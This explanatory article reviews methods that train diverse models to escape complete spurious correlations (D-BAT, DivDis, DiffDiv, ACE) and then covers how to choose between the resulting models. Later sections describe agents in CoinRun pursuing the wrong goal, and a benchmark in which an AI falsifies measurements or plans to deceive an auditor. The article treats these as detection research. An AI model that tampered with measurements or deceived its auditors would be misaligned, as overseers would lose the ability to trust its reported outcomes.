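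A method can still be useful despite a mismatch. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 73.3% for D-BAT on MNIST-CIFAR using unlabelled images with randomly chosen digits, a mix rate of one half. The mix rate also mattered less on celebrity portraits. Benoit and colleagues made a version of CelebA in which gender perfectly predicted hair colour in the source data, and measured average accuracy on hair colour.

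| Mix rate of the unlabelled portraits | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 1/2 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but it scored less than two points lower at the other method's best rate. With no conflicting portraits, the methods scored 10 to 13 points lower. For a user collecting unlabelled data, getting some conflicting examples may therefore matter much more than getting the ideal share.

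A user can't easily measure that share, because the mix rate depends on two rules and at least one of them is unknown. The mix rate also depends on the network, since different networks learn different shortcuts. Benoit and colleagues showed this by training D-BAT on CIFAR-10 photographs with two artificial shortcuts, each of which predicted every source label. A plain fully connected network tended to learn one shortcut, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, tended to learn the other.

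In one set of unlabelled photographs, the true rule conflicted with the fully connected network's shortcut in every photograph and with ResNet-18's shortcut in half of them. The fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. In another set, these proportions were swapped. The fully connected network then reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. The source data were the same both times, so which network did better depended only on the unlabelled photographs.

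These scores are less informative about what the models learned. The test photographs had the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. For the better network in each case, the correct label was therefore always the opposite of its shortcut's answer. A second model that merely reversed the shortcut on such photographs would also have scored well.

### Telling source from target

A model can reverse another's answers on the target data and still fit the source data if it can tell which collection an input comes from. Pagliardini and colleagues name this as a limitation of D-BAT. The method fails to produce models that use different features when distinguishing source from target inputs is easier than learning a new feature. The second model could then follow this rule:

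h₂(x) = h₁(x) if x looks like source data, and the opposite of h₁(x) if x looks like target data.

Such a model fits the source labels as well as h₁ does and disagrees with it on every target input, so both terms of D-BAT's loss are as low as they can be. For example, if staining distinguished the new hospital's tissue slides from the others, h₂ could learn to recognise that staining and reverse h₁'s predictions on those slides. If h₁ were right on 80% of the new hospital's patches, h₂ would be right on 20%, and it would have learned nothing new about tumours.

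DivDis would not reward a complete reversal, since its loss penalises a model that reverses another's answers as much as one that copies them. But making the heads' answers independent doesn't rule out the underlying shortcut. For example, a head could detect the new hospital's patches and label the darker half as tumours. If brightness were unrelated to the other head's answers, the penalty would be zero.

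The shortcut is hardest to use when source and target inputs differ only in how they combine the same features. Suppose the unlabelled MNIST-CIFAR images pair every 0 with a truck and every 1 with a car. To recognise an image as target data, a network has to detect that the digit and photograph don't match, which requires distinguishing cars from trucks. A model that predicts from the digit but reverses its prediction on every mismatched image gives the same answers as one that classifies the photograph. If the unlabelled photographs instead show frogs and cats, the network only has to detect that they contain no car or truck. This may help explain why D-BAT's accuracy was only 58.0% with such photographs.

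Pagliardini and colleagues also tried to do without separate target data. They created unlabelled points by moving training points a short distance to where the models disagreed most. This worked in a two-dimensional example but not for images. Deep networks can change their answers when pixels change slightly, so it is usually easy to find a nearby image on which two networks disagree, even if they use the same features.

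### Generating the unlabelled images

Another way to obtain conflicting images is to generate them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) does this with DiffDiv, which uses a diffusion model trained on the correlated source images. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

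DiffDiv trains a set of classifiers to fit the real labelled images while disagreeing on 3,000 generated ones. Scimeca and colleagues tested it on three datasets in which several features predicted every source label. ColorDSprites contains simple shapes that vary in colour, size, shape and orientation. UTKFace contains portraits labelled by ethnicity, gender and age. In CelebA, the features they used were pale skin and oval faces. For each dataset, they trained 100 networks with each of five disagreement losses, including the mutual information loss from DivDis.

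The diffusion models generated combinations that were absent from their training data, such as green hearts. Scimeca and colleagues tracked how often this happened on ColorDSprites, using a nearly perfect classifier trained on all combinations. Early in training, many generated images had new combinations but didn't look much like the real data. As training continued, the images became more realistic, but fewer had new combinations. Eventually the model reproduced its training data closely and the new combinations largely disappeared. DiffDiv therefore stops training the diffusion model early.

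Unseen combinations appear because the model hasn't fitted its training data exactly. A perfect fit to a finite collection would only reproduce that collection. An imperfect model has to fill the gaps, and Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the inductive bias of diffusion models may explain the results. They cite other studies in which such models represented features separately. A network that handles colour and shape partly separately can combine a colour from one group of images with a shape from another. Nothing in the source data requires this, so DiffDiv relies on the diffusion model's inductive bias to generate the conflicting combinations that the data lack.

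Scimeca and colleagues found that networks trained on generated images disagreed almost as much as networks trained on real images that lacked the correlation. On their measures, the difference was almost always within 5%. But disagreement is only useful if it leads networks to learn other features. To check this, the researchers tested each network on separate image sets in which only one feature determined the label, and counted it as using the feature whose set it classified most accurately. Without a disagreement loss, all 100 networks used the same shortcut. The table shows how many of the 100 switched to another feature with the loss.

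| Dataset and shortcut | Real images, best of five losses | Generated images, best of five losses | Real images, mutual information | Generated images, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites, colour | 16 | 11 | 14 | 6 |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 38 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| CelebA, pale skin | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

At least three quarters of the networks trained on generated images still used the shortcut. Many of the others may not have learned another feature well, because the losses that got the most networks to stop using the shortcut also reduced accuracy on images with the original correlation. On CelebA, the loss that got nine networks to stop using it lowered average accuracy from 85.7% to 65.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy on the neglected features rose by only 0.5 to 8 points across the datasets and losses.

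An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), shows this trade-off more clearly. With one loss, 46 of 100 networks stopped favouring ethnicity, but average accuracy on images with the original correlation fell from 93.1% to 58.8%. Networks that do barely better than guessing on the source distribution aren't in the near-optimal set, so they don't count as alternative solutions.

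DiffDiv also doesn't yet show that users can do without real target data. Scimeca and colleagues chose the weight of each disagreement loss using real images without the correlation, but the method is meant for users who don't have such images.

### When more labelled data cannot help

Some methods use labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for the intended feature among those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that this can be impossible even with unlimited data.

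In the model they analyse, all variables follow Gaussian distributions. The label y depends on some features in the same way everywhere, while the spurious features in environment e are

spurious features = μ_e · y + noise,

where μ_e gives the strength and direction of the correlation in that environment. If μ_e is the same everywhere, no method can identify the intended features, however many examples it has. In this model the environments differ only in μ_e, so with equal values they all have the same distribution. Every set of features, including the spurious ones, then has an equally stable relation to the label.

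The result concerns labelled environments, so it doesn't apply directly to diversification. But the obstacle resembles a mix rate of zero, because more data of the same kind don't help separate the rules. If the correlation varies across labelled environments, they can show which features are stable. Unlabelled target data can only show that the rules conflict, so the user still needs other information to choose between them.

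The number of environments needed depends on how many independent directions the spurious features have. Zhou and colleagues prove that the intended features are almost always identifiable if differences between environments cover all of these directions. Covering ten directions takes at least eleven environments, though fewer can be enough when the spurious features have a simpler structure. Under further conditions, halving the variation between environments quadruples the number of examples needed.

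In simulations, increasing the variation sixfold raised the share of intended features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Taking ten times as many samples raised it from 70% to 100%, but the two tests started from different conditions, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues also report higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA in what they call high-diversity settings. Those settings removed the shared correlation instead of only varying it, so the results are weaker evidence that variation itself helps.

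A practical method may fail to find the intended features even when the unlabelled data has enough variation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would succeed with a manageable number of examples, but no fast algorithm could. This conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that a related search problem is hard.

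## Can disagreement be confined to the inputs that call for it?

D-BAT rewards two models for disagreeing on every target input, and DivDis rewards them for giving independent answers, so each suits one particular mix rate. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, instead lets the user set a lower bound on the mix rate. If the user is confident that the two rules conflict on at least a tenth of the target inputs, ACE trains the models to disagree on a tenth of them and neither rewards nor penalizes disagreement on the rest.

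The network has the same layout as in DivDis, with a shared backbone and, in all the experiments, two heads. The user doesn't have to know which target inputs cause the conflict. In each batch, ACE picks the inputs on which the heads' predictions differ most and trains the heads as if those predictions were correct labels. This is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

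### The loss for two heads

With two possible labels, the heads can disagree in two ways. In pattern (0, 1), head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1. In pattern (1, 0), the answers are the other way round. In the basic version of ACE, each pattern has its own lower bound, r₀₁ or r₁₀. For a batch of N target inputs, one step works as follows:

1. For every input x, compute the probability of pattern (0, 1), which is p₁(0 | x) · p₂(1 | x).
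2. Select the N · r₀₁ inputs (rounded down) with the highest values. Call this set S₀₁.
3. Select S₁₀ in the same way for pattern (1, 0).
4. Compute the loss on the selected inputs:

L_ACE = average over S₀₁ of −[log p₁(0 | x) + log p₂(1 | x)] + average over S₁₀ of −[log p₁(1 | x) + log p₂(0 | x)].

Training minimises the two heads' classification loss on the source data plus λ · L_ACE, where the user chooses the weight λ. The two logarithms in each bracket add up to the logarithm of the pattern's probability, so ACE always selects the inputs on which its loss is already lowest.

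Suppose label 1 means "waterbird", the batch has ten target images, and both bounds are 0.2. ACE then selects two images per pattern. The probabilities below are invented.

| Image | Head 1, "waterbird" | Head 2, "waterbird" | Pattern (0, 1) | Pattern (1, 0) | Assigned labels | Heads after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.14 | – | – |
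| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1 and 0 | 0.83 and 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 1 and 0 | 0.76 and 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.27 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0 and 1 | 0.34 and 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0 and 1 | 0.24 and 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.14 | – | – |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | – |

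Gradient descent on this loss moves each head's log-odds towards the assigned label, in proportion to the gap between the head's probability and that label. On image 3, head 2 gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.40 and the assigned label is 0, so the gap is 0.40. The last column shows a step that moves every log-odds value by its gap, which lowers L_ACE from 1.83 to 1.34 (with natural logarithms). In a real network the step changes shared weights, so the predictions on the other six images would also change a little, but those images contribute nothing to this loss.

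On the same batch, D-BAT's agreement loss would be highest on images 1 and 10, where the heads agree most firmly and the two rules probably agree too. ACE also differs from DivDis in how it treats uncertain predictions. Two heads that output 50% for everything have no mutual information, but ACE gives them a loss of 1.39 on every selected image. Daniels and colleagues therefore describe the disagreement they want as confident and selective.

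A known risk of self-training is that early mistakes become training labels and reinforce themselves. Because the heads' predictions are mostly noise at the start, ACE raises the bound from zero in equal steps, and the first epochs select only the clearest disagreements. Removing this schedule substantially reduced performance when the final bound was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, but made only a modest difference when the bound was 0.1.

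### When the correct pair reaches the minimum

Daniels and colleagues argue for ACE by requiring that a disagreement loss be "proper", meaning that the correct pair of rules attains the loss's lowest possible value. Minimising a proper loss at least doesn't push training away from that pair.

ACE is proper exactly when neither bound exceeds the true share of its pattern. The correct pair assigns probability 1 to the right answers on every target input. If at least N · r₀₁ inputs truly have pattern (0, 1), all the inputs ACE selects for that pattern have it, and their loss is zero. The same holds for the other pattern. If a bound is too high, there are too few conflicting inputs, and ACE has to select one on which the rules agree. The correct pair then has a positive loss on that input, which some wrong pair could avoid.

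| Method | When the correct pair attains the minimum |
|---|---|
| ACE | The bound for each pattern is at or below its true share |
| DivDis | The mix rate equals P₁(0) · P₂(1) + P₁(1) · P₂(0), where P₁ and P₂ are the two rules' label proportions |
| D-BAT | The mix rate is 1 |

The DivDis condition gives a mix rate of one half when the labels are balanced, and a different rate when they are not. Daniels and colleagues used a version of CelebA-CC in which the source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. They varied the mix rate of the target portraits and found that the rules "blond" and "woman" were independent at a rate of about 0.75.

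D-BAT's condition concerns the agreement loss alone, and it would be less strict if the second model had to fit the source labels exactly.

A proper loss can still be useless for finding the correct pair. Ordinary training is proper because the correct pair has no error on the source data, but a pair of identical shortcuts has no error there either. ACE has a milder form of this problem when the bound is low. Suppose target points are spread evenly over the square and the bound is 0.1 for each pattern. "Below centre" and the diagonal boundary disagree on an eighth of the points in each direction. With confident heads, this pair has zero loss, as does the correct pair, "below centre" and "right of centre". The correct pair becomes the single best pair of straight boundaries only when the bounds rise to 0.25 each. A bound far below the true share therefore leaves many wrong pairs unpenalised,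 though setting it too high penalises the correct pair.

A bound that holds for the whole target set can fail in a single batch. The proof ranks the whole set at once, but the experiments used batches of 64 target inputs. If the bound for one pattern is 0.05, ACE selects three inputs per batch. Suppose the pattern's true share is also 0.05, so that the bound holds for the whole set. More than a third of random batches will still contain fewer than three inputs with that pattern, and in those batches ACE trains the heads to disagree on inputs where they shouldn't. A user is therefore better off setting the bound somewhat below the true share.

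Separate bounds also cause trouble when one kind of conflict is much rarer than the other. In the usual CelebA-CC target data, dark-haired women make up 49% of portraits and blond men only 1%. The total mix rate is one half, but a bound of 0.05 for each pattern would be too high for blond men. Daniels and colleagues therefore used a version that combines the two patterns on their three unbalanced datasets and kept the separate bounds for the balanced ones. The choice had a significant effect on performance, and each version did better on the kind of data they used it for. A user without target labels would have to know or guess whether their data was balanced.

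### Six datasets and five mix rates

The main experiment compares ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on datasets with a complete spurious correlation, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The datasets are the square, MNIST-Fashion, MNIST-CIFAR, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-label version of MultiNLI-CC. Daniels and colleagues altered the square so that its points cluster tightly in the middle of each quadrant. This makes the problem easier for self-training, which works best when empty space separates the classes.

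They ran ACE with total bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They scored each method on both features, one per head, because the source data don't favor either feature. ACE beat the older methods only when its bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. A bound of 0.5 doesn't hold at mix rates of 0.1 and 0.25, and a bound of 0.1 holds but is loose at the higher rates. The older losses were sensitive to the mix rate in the way the propositions predict.

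ACE with the 0.5 bound roughly matched or beat the other methods on worst-group accuracy for the intended feature across the three realistic datasets, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis learned the intended feature better than the spurious one, although the source labels support both equally and ordinary training prefers the spurious one. DivDis therefore hadn't cleanly recovered both rules, even though its accuracy on birds alone would look like a success.

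The tuning used no target labels, which makes the comparison more realistic than most of the earlier ones, but it was probably unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues chose settings by the total loss on held-out data, with classification and disagreement weighted equally. They acknowledge that this weighting has no justification for D-BAT when the mix rate is below 1. It led them to penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.3, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues had needed values as small as 10⁻⁶ on some data. Daniels and colleagues also tuned all the methods at each dataset's default mix rate, usually near one half, which is close to the best case for DivDis and a bad one for D-BAT.

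For ACE itself, the criterion worked very well, with total held-out loss almost perfectly correlated with error on the target data. Held-out loss on the source data alone was misleading, because the runs that fitted the source best tended to do worst after the shift.

### Waterbirds with the exceptions left in

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds, where some training images have a background that doesn't match the bird. Both heads are trained only on bird labels, so a head that predicts from the background gets these images wrong. The table gives test accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs for the worst group.

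| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% (± 2.3) |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% (± 8.1) |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% (± 12.8) |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% (± 10.2) |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% (± 23.4) |

ACE's three-point lead over DivDis in the worst group is well within the spread of the DivDis runs. Its lead of nearly 18 points on the background is much harder to dismiss. But the table also shows that when ACE used a lower bound of 0.1, its worst-group accuracy was almost 14 points below that of DivDis and hardly better than that of ordinary training. This happened even though the bound is true, since half of the birds in the test set are over the wrong background.

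In a second version of the test, one head received bird labels and the other received background labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds then rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first, which works poorly when the first relies on a mix of bird and background features. Worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6% for ACE with the 0.5 bound and stayed about the same for DivDis, at 66.9%.

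### Estimating the mix rate

The discussion so far assumes that the user can choose a good bound. Domain knowledge sometimes makes this possible, but Daniels and colleagues also tried to infer the bound from unlabelled data. As long as the bound is below the true mix rate, the heads can disagree confidently on all the selected inputs, including held-out ones, and the loss stays low. Above the true rate, ACE has to select inputs on which the rules agree, so the held-out loss should rise. Losses can be compared across bounds because L_ACE is an average over the selected inputs.

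They trained ACE on the four image datasets over a grid of settings, varying both the total bound and the bound for the rarer pattern, and plotted the held-out loss. This loss was a very strong indicator of the true mix rate on MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-CIFAR, and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

Choosing a bound from the curve requires a threshold for how much the loss may rise. Daniels and colleagues took the highest bound whose loss stayed within the lowest 20% of the range, which worked reasonably well. They acknowledge that the threshold was ad hoc and that they chose it knowing the true mix rates and the test results. Nobody has shown that 20% works on a dataset that wasn't used to choose it. The search also takes many training runs, and it worked least well on the realistic images, where a user would need it most.

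### The coin at the far right

ACE first drew attention in 2023 through CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was then moved to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

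This is a complete spurious correlation with a reward in place of a label. Getting the coin and going right earn the same reward in every training level, and going right seems easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied ACE to the problem by treating the reward as something to classify. Their procedure had five steps:

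1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right, and keep examples of rewarded and unrewarded moments. Each example holds two successive images and a code for the agent's action.
2. Explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly right, and save the first 50 time steps of each. The agent receives no reward here.
3. Use ACE to find two reward functions that both fit the labelled moments but differ on the new ones. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin.
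4. Show a person one typical high-scoring image for each function and ask which is correct.
5. Train the agent for 100,000 more time steps on levels with random coins, with the chosen function supplying the reward.

A "prudent" variant maximised the average of the two functions instead of asking the person. The table shows how often each agent reached the coin in 50,000 test levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
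|---|---|
| Fixed routine that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

The first row matters because the coin often lies in the path of an agent that ignores it. Ordinary training beat the routine in that row by fewer than four points, which Armstrong and colleagues plausibly attribute to avoiding obstacles better. ACE beat the routine by sixteen points. In one level, both trained agents jump over the coin. The ordinary agent then jumps against the right-hand wall forever, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin.

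So ACE separated the two goals, but the size of the gain is hard to judge. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. It's unclear how many of these misses came from a faulty reward function and how many from ordinary deaths in lava, because Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent that receives the true reward on such levels. Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent also had extra practice on levels with randomly placed coins.

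If a designer can reward the agent in some unusual levels, a simpler remedy is to include those levels in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Such levels don't always help as much. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept relying on its location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

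*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) pursues the same remedy more systematically. Its method looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned. In small grid worlds, the method made agents more robust than training on randomly generated levels did, though it didn't always find the ideal policy. It needs the true reward in all those levels, a requirement ACE tries to avoid.

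Researchers are still studying which goal an agent learns when several earn the same reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with different targets, and then offered each agent pairs of other objects. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent and tended to follow shape more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. In an earlier maze test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preferred feature evidently varies with the set-up, so there is reason to generate the alternatives explicitly instead of trying to predict which one an agent will learn.

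### Who developed ACE

Outsiders could not check how the CoinRun agent had arrived at its two reward functions, because Armstrong and colleagues called ACE "a proprietary algorithm" and did not publish its loss. Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. Kahn's 2023 *Fortune* article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that the company had a patent pending and had just raised $730,000. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, described an earlier demonstration in which the training photographs showed tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. Their method produced a classifier that detected the tanks instead of the brightness, but when a reader asked for technical details, the reply was that these would appear in a forthcoming paper.

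The 2025 paper does give the loss, the proofs and the settings. Several of its authors work for Aligned AI, which also paid for part of the research, and a footnote again mentions a pending patent. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the paper includes more discussion of its weaknesses than most. But the developers of ACE ran all the comparisons above, including tuning the competing methods, and the published loss may differ from the one used for the CoinRun result.

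### Real outcomes and falsified readings

The 2025 paper's application to AI alignment concerns measurement tampering. Developers often train an AI system on measurements of an outcome because they can't observe the outcome directly, and the system might learn to falsify the measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing ways to detect this.

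In "Diamond in a vault", each input is a short computer program that puts a diamond in a vault, lets a "protector" and a "robber" run some code, then takes three readings: the vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description. The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code overwrites the functions that report the shine and description. All three readings are then positive even though the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. In a real positive, all three readings are positive and the diamond is still there.

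The labelled examples come from a trusted set, where the code is simple enough to rule out tampering and the readings are always right. The untrusted set contains more complicated code, and about one example in ten is a fake positive. The benchmark uses AUC to measure how well a detector scores real positives above fake ones.

"The diamond is there" and "all the readings are positive" thus both fit every trusted example. ACE uses the trusted set as source data and the untrusted set as target data. In these data, the readings are practically always positive when the diamond is present, so the two rules can conflict in only one direction. Daniels and colleagues therefore kept only the disagreement pattern in which the first head predicts "no diamond" and the second predicts "positive readings". This also determines in advance which head is the detector. DivDis has no comparable way to encode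 knowledge of how the rules can conflict.

They tested ACE with a bound of 0.1 on this dataset and on "Generated stories", in which an AI must earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the stories and supplied the auditor's findings and the true outcome. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, especially on the stories, where it also beat the simple baselines substantially.

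A method from the original benchmark, "probing for evidence of tamper", did best on both, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. The probing method uses examples in which the readings contradict one another, such as high hardness but no diamond in the description, which often means that an attempt at tampering partly failed. It trains a simple classifier on the network's internal features to tell these examples from trusted ones, then uses the classifier to flag successful tampering.

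ACE ignores the untrusted readings and treats those examples as unlabelled. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be useful against a system sophisticated enough to leave no failed attempts behind. This is plausible, but they did not report deleting the examples with contradictory readings and comparing the methods again, which would be the obvious test. ACE may also have benefited indirectly from the untrusted readings. Detectors in this benchmark start from a network that has already learned to predict readings on both sets, so the network's features probably reflect the untrusted readings too.

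Roger and colleagues had reported lower AUCs for the same probing method, about 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the underlying networks were trained explain the gap, and they advise against comparing figures across the two papers. If such differences changed the score on the stories by ten points, their effect would be larger than many of the differences between methods that these benchmarks are meant to detect.

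In an online review of the benchmark, Daniels called it a useful testbed but questioned how widely the approach applies, because for most important tasks people can't build several robust measurements of the outcome. ACE doesn't need several measurements, but it still needs a trusted set in which the available measurements are correct.

The untrusted programs are also generally harder than the trusted ones, even without tampering, which gives the heads something irrelevant to disagree about. A head could answer "no diamond" whenever the code looks complicated and still get every trusted example right. The 2025 paper lists this as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations, along with its sensitivity to the bound. Heads may satisfy the loss by disagreeing over unrelated features, just as D-BAT's second model can reverse its answers on anything that looks like target data. Selecting a few inputs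 per batch doesn't prevent this, because the loss doesn't require them to be the ones on which the intended rules conflict.

Daniels and colleagues propose penalising networks for representing source and target inputs differently. This could remove the shortcut, but Rosenfeld and Garg warned that such training can also erase the features a second head would need.

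## How is the right solution picked from the set?

In the tampering benchmark, the two rules could conflict in only one direction, which identified the detector head in advance. Users usually have no such information. They have several models that fit the source data equally well and have to find out which one to use.

Held-out source data can't identify the right solution. Every member of the near-optimal set is wrong on at most a share ε of source inputs, so the source accuracies of any two members differ by at most ε. Two members can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2ε of source inputs. If ε is 1%, their source accuracies differ by at most one percentage point, but their target accuracies may differ by fifty.

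This seems to conflict with reports that source accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reports that some studies found a strong linear correlation, while others found none or a negative one. Part of the explanation may be that a correlation is easy to find among models of very different quality, and the near-optimal set contains only good ones.

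Labels from another shifted distribution aren't a safe substitute for labels from the target data. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues found that the classifiers that did best on the validation hospital usually weren't the best on the test hospital, although neither hospital was in the training data. The user needs either labels from the target data or some knowledge of which features should matter.

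### Three ways to choose a head

Once DivDis has trained its heads to disagree, there are three ways to choose between them.

- Active querying scores each target input by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|. A person labels the m inputs with the highest scores, and the user keeps the head that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues used this by default, with m = 16.
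- Random querying uses labels for a random sample of target inputs. People can label the sample before training starts, but many of their labels go to inputs on which the heads agree.
- Inspection needs no target labels. Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, shows what each head responds to, and a person compares those regions with the ones that should matter. Where a dataset already has outlines of the objects, a program could do the comparison.

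Inspection uses only source images, but this doesn't contradict the argument above, because the person inspecting them supplies the missing information. On MNIST-CIFAR, a single source image was enough to tell the digit head from the photograph head. That dataset suits the technique unusually well, since the two features never overlap. A heat map would be much less useful if one head used an object's colour and the other used its shape, or on tissue slides where nobody is sure what the right feature looks like.

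### The number of labels

An appendix to the DivDis paper gives a bound on the number of random labels required. Suppose there are N heads, and the best is more accurate on the target data than the second best by Δ. To pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

target inputs. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over m random examples is likely to stray from the true average. If every head's measured accuracy is within Δ/2 of its true accuracy, the best head comes out on top. For one head, the probability of a larger error is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). Multiplying by N covers all the heads, and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula.

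With δ at 5%, the bound gives these numbers:

| Accuracy gap between the best two heads | Labels for 2 heads | Labels for 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 877 | 1,337 |
| 25 points | 141 | 214 |
| 50 points | 36 | 54 |

Adding heads does little by itself to raise the number of labels needed, because N appears only inside a logarithm. The accuracy gap between the best two heads has a much larger effect, and extra heads tend to shrink it. Suppose 20 straight boundaries fan out evenly across the empty quadrants of the square, from horizontal to vertical. The best two then differ by only about two points of target accuracy, and the bound rises to roughly 31,000 labels. Nobody would need that many in practice, since choosing the second-best head would lower accuracy by only those two points. By the same proof, 1,337 labels are enough to get within ten points of the best of 20 heads, however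 small the gap.

The bound is also very loose for two heads. Suppose they disagree on half of the target inputs and the better one is right on three quarters of those. Their accuracies then differ by 25 points, so the bound requires 141 labels. By direct calculation, about 20 random labels give a 95% chance of choosing the better head, and nine are enough if they all fall on inputs where the heads disagree.

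Measured label counts were lower still. On MNIST-CIFAR, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying worked with 32. One label can be enough because active querying selects the disputed inputs on which both heads are most confident, and the better head is probably right more often on those than on a typical disputed input.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways of using target labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, varying the number of labels from 4 to 128. The first adds the labeled target examples to the source data and trains as usual. The second, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network as usual and then retrains only its last layer on a small set balanced between the groups. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both methods with 128 labels.

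This difference is large, but the methods differed in more than their labels. DivDis also used unlabelled target images, which the other two methods did not. Those two, however, received examples chosen by group, which requires someone to know the spurious feature. Lee and colleagues add that their 16 labels give DivDis no unfair advantage over methods such as JTT, whose developers used labelled target data to choose settings.

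For Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues held out 1% of the test hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, and measured each classifier's accuracy on them. This accuracy had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the full test data. Hundreds of labels are a lot compared with 16, but besides identifying the best classifier, they give a rough estimate of its accuracy.

### What accuracy on disputed inputs means

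Actively chosen labels don't provide an estimate of accuracy on the target data. Suppose two heads disagree on a tenth of the target inputs and are both right on the rest. If the better head is right on 80% of the disputed inputs and the other head is right on the remaining 20%, their target accuracies are 98% and 92%. On a labelled sample of disputed inputs, they would score about 80% and 20%. They would get the same scores if they disagreed on half of the target inputs, although their target accuracies would then be 90% and 60%. Labelling disputed inputs also can't detect errors on inputs where the heads agree. A user who wants to know whether the chosen head is good enough to deploy still needs labels for a random sample of target inputs.

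The ranking of two heads is sound, however, because they are right or wrong together wherever they agree, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the inputs they dispute. The one weakness is that the most disputed inputs may not be typical of all the disputed ones.

The ranking is less reliable with many heads. For confident heads, the score used in active querying is highest when half of them give each answer. In the fan of 20 boundaries, the inputs that split the heads evenly all lie close to the diagonal. Sixteen labels there would all give the same information, that the right boundary is among the ten steeper ones, so those ten would remain tied. Choosing each input to label after seeing the previous label halves the number of candidates each time, so about five labels are enough.

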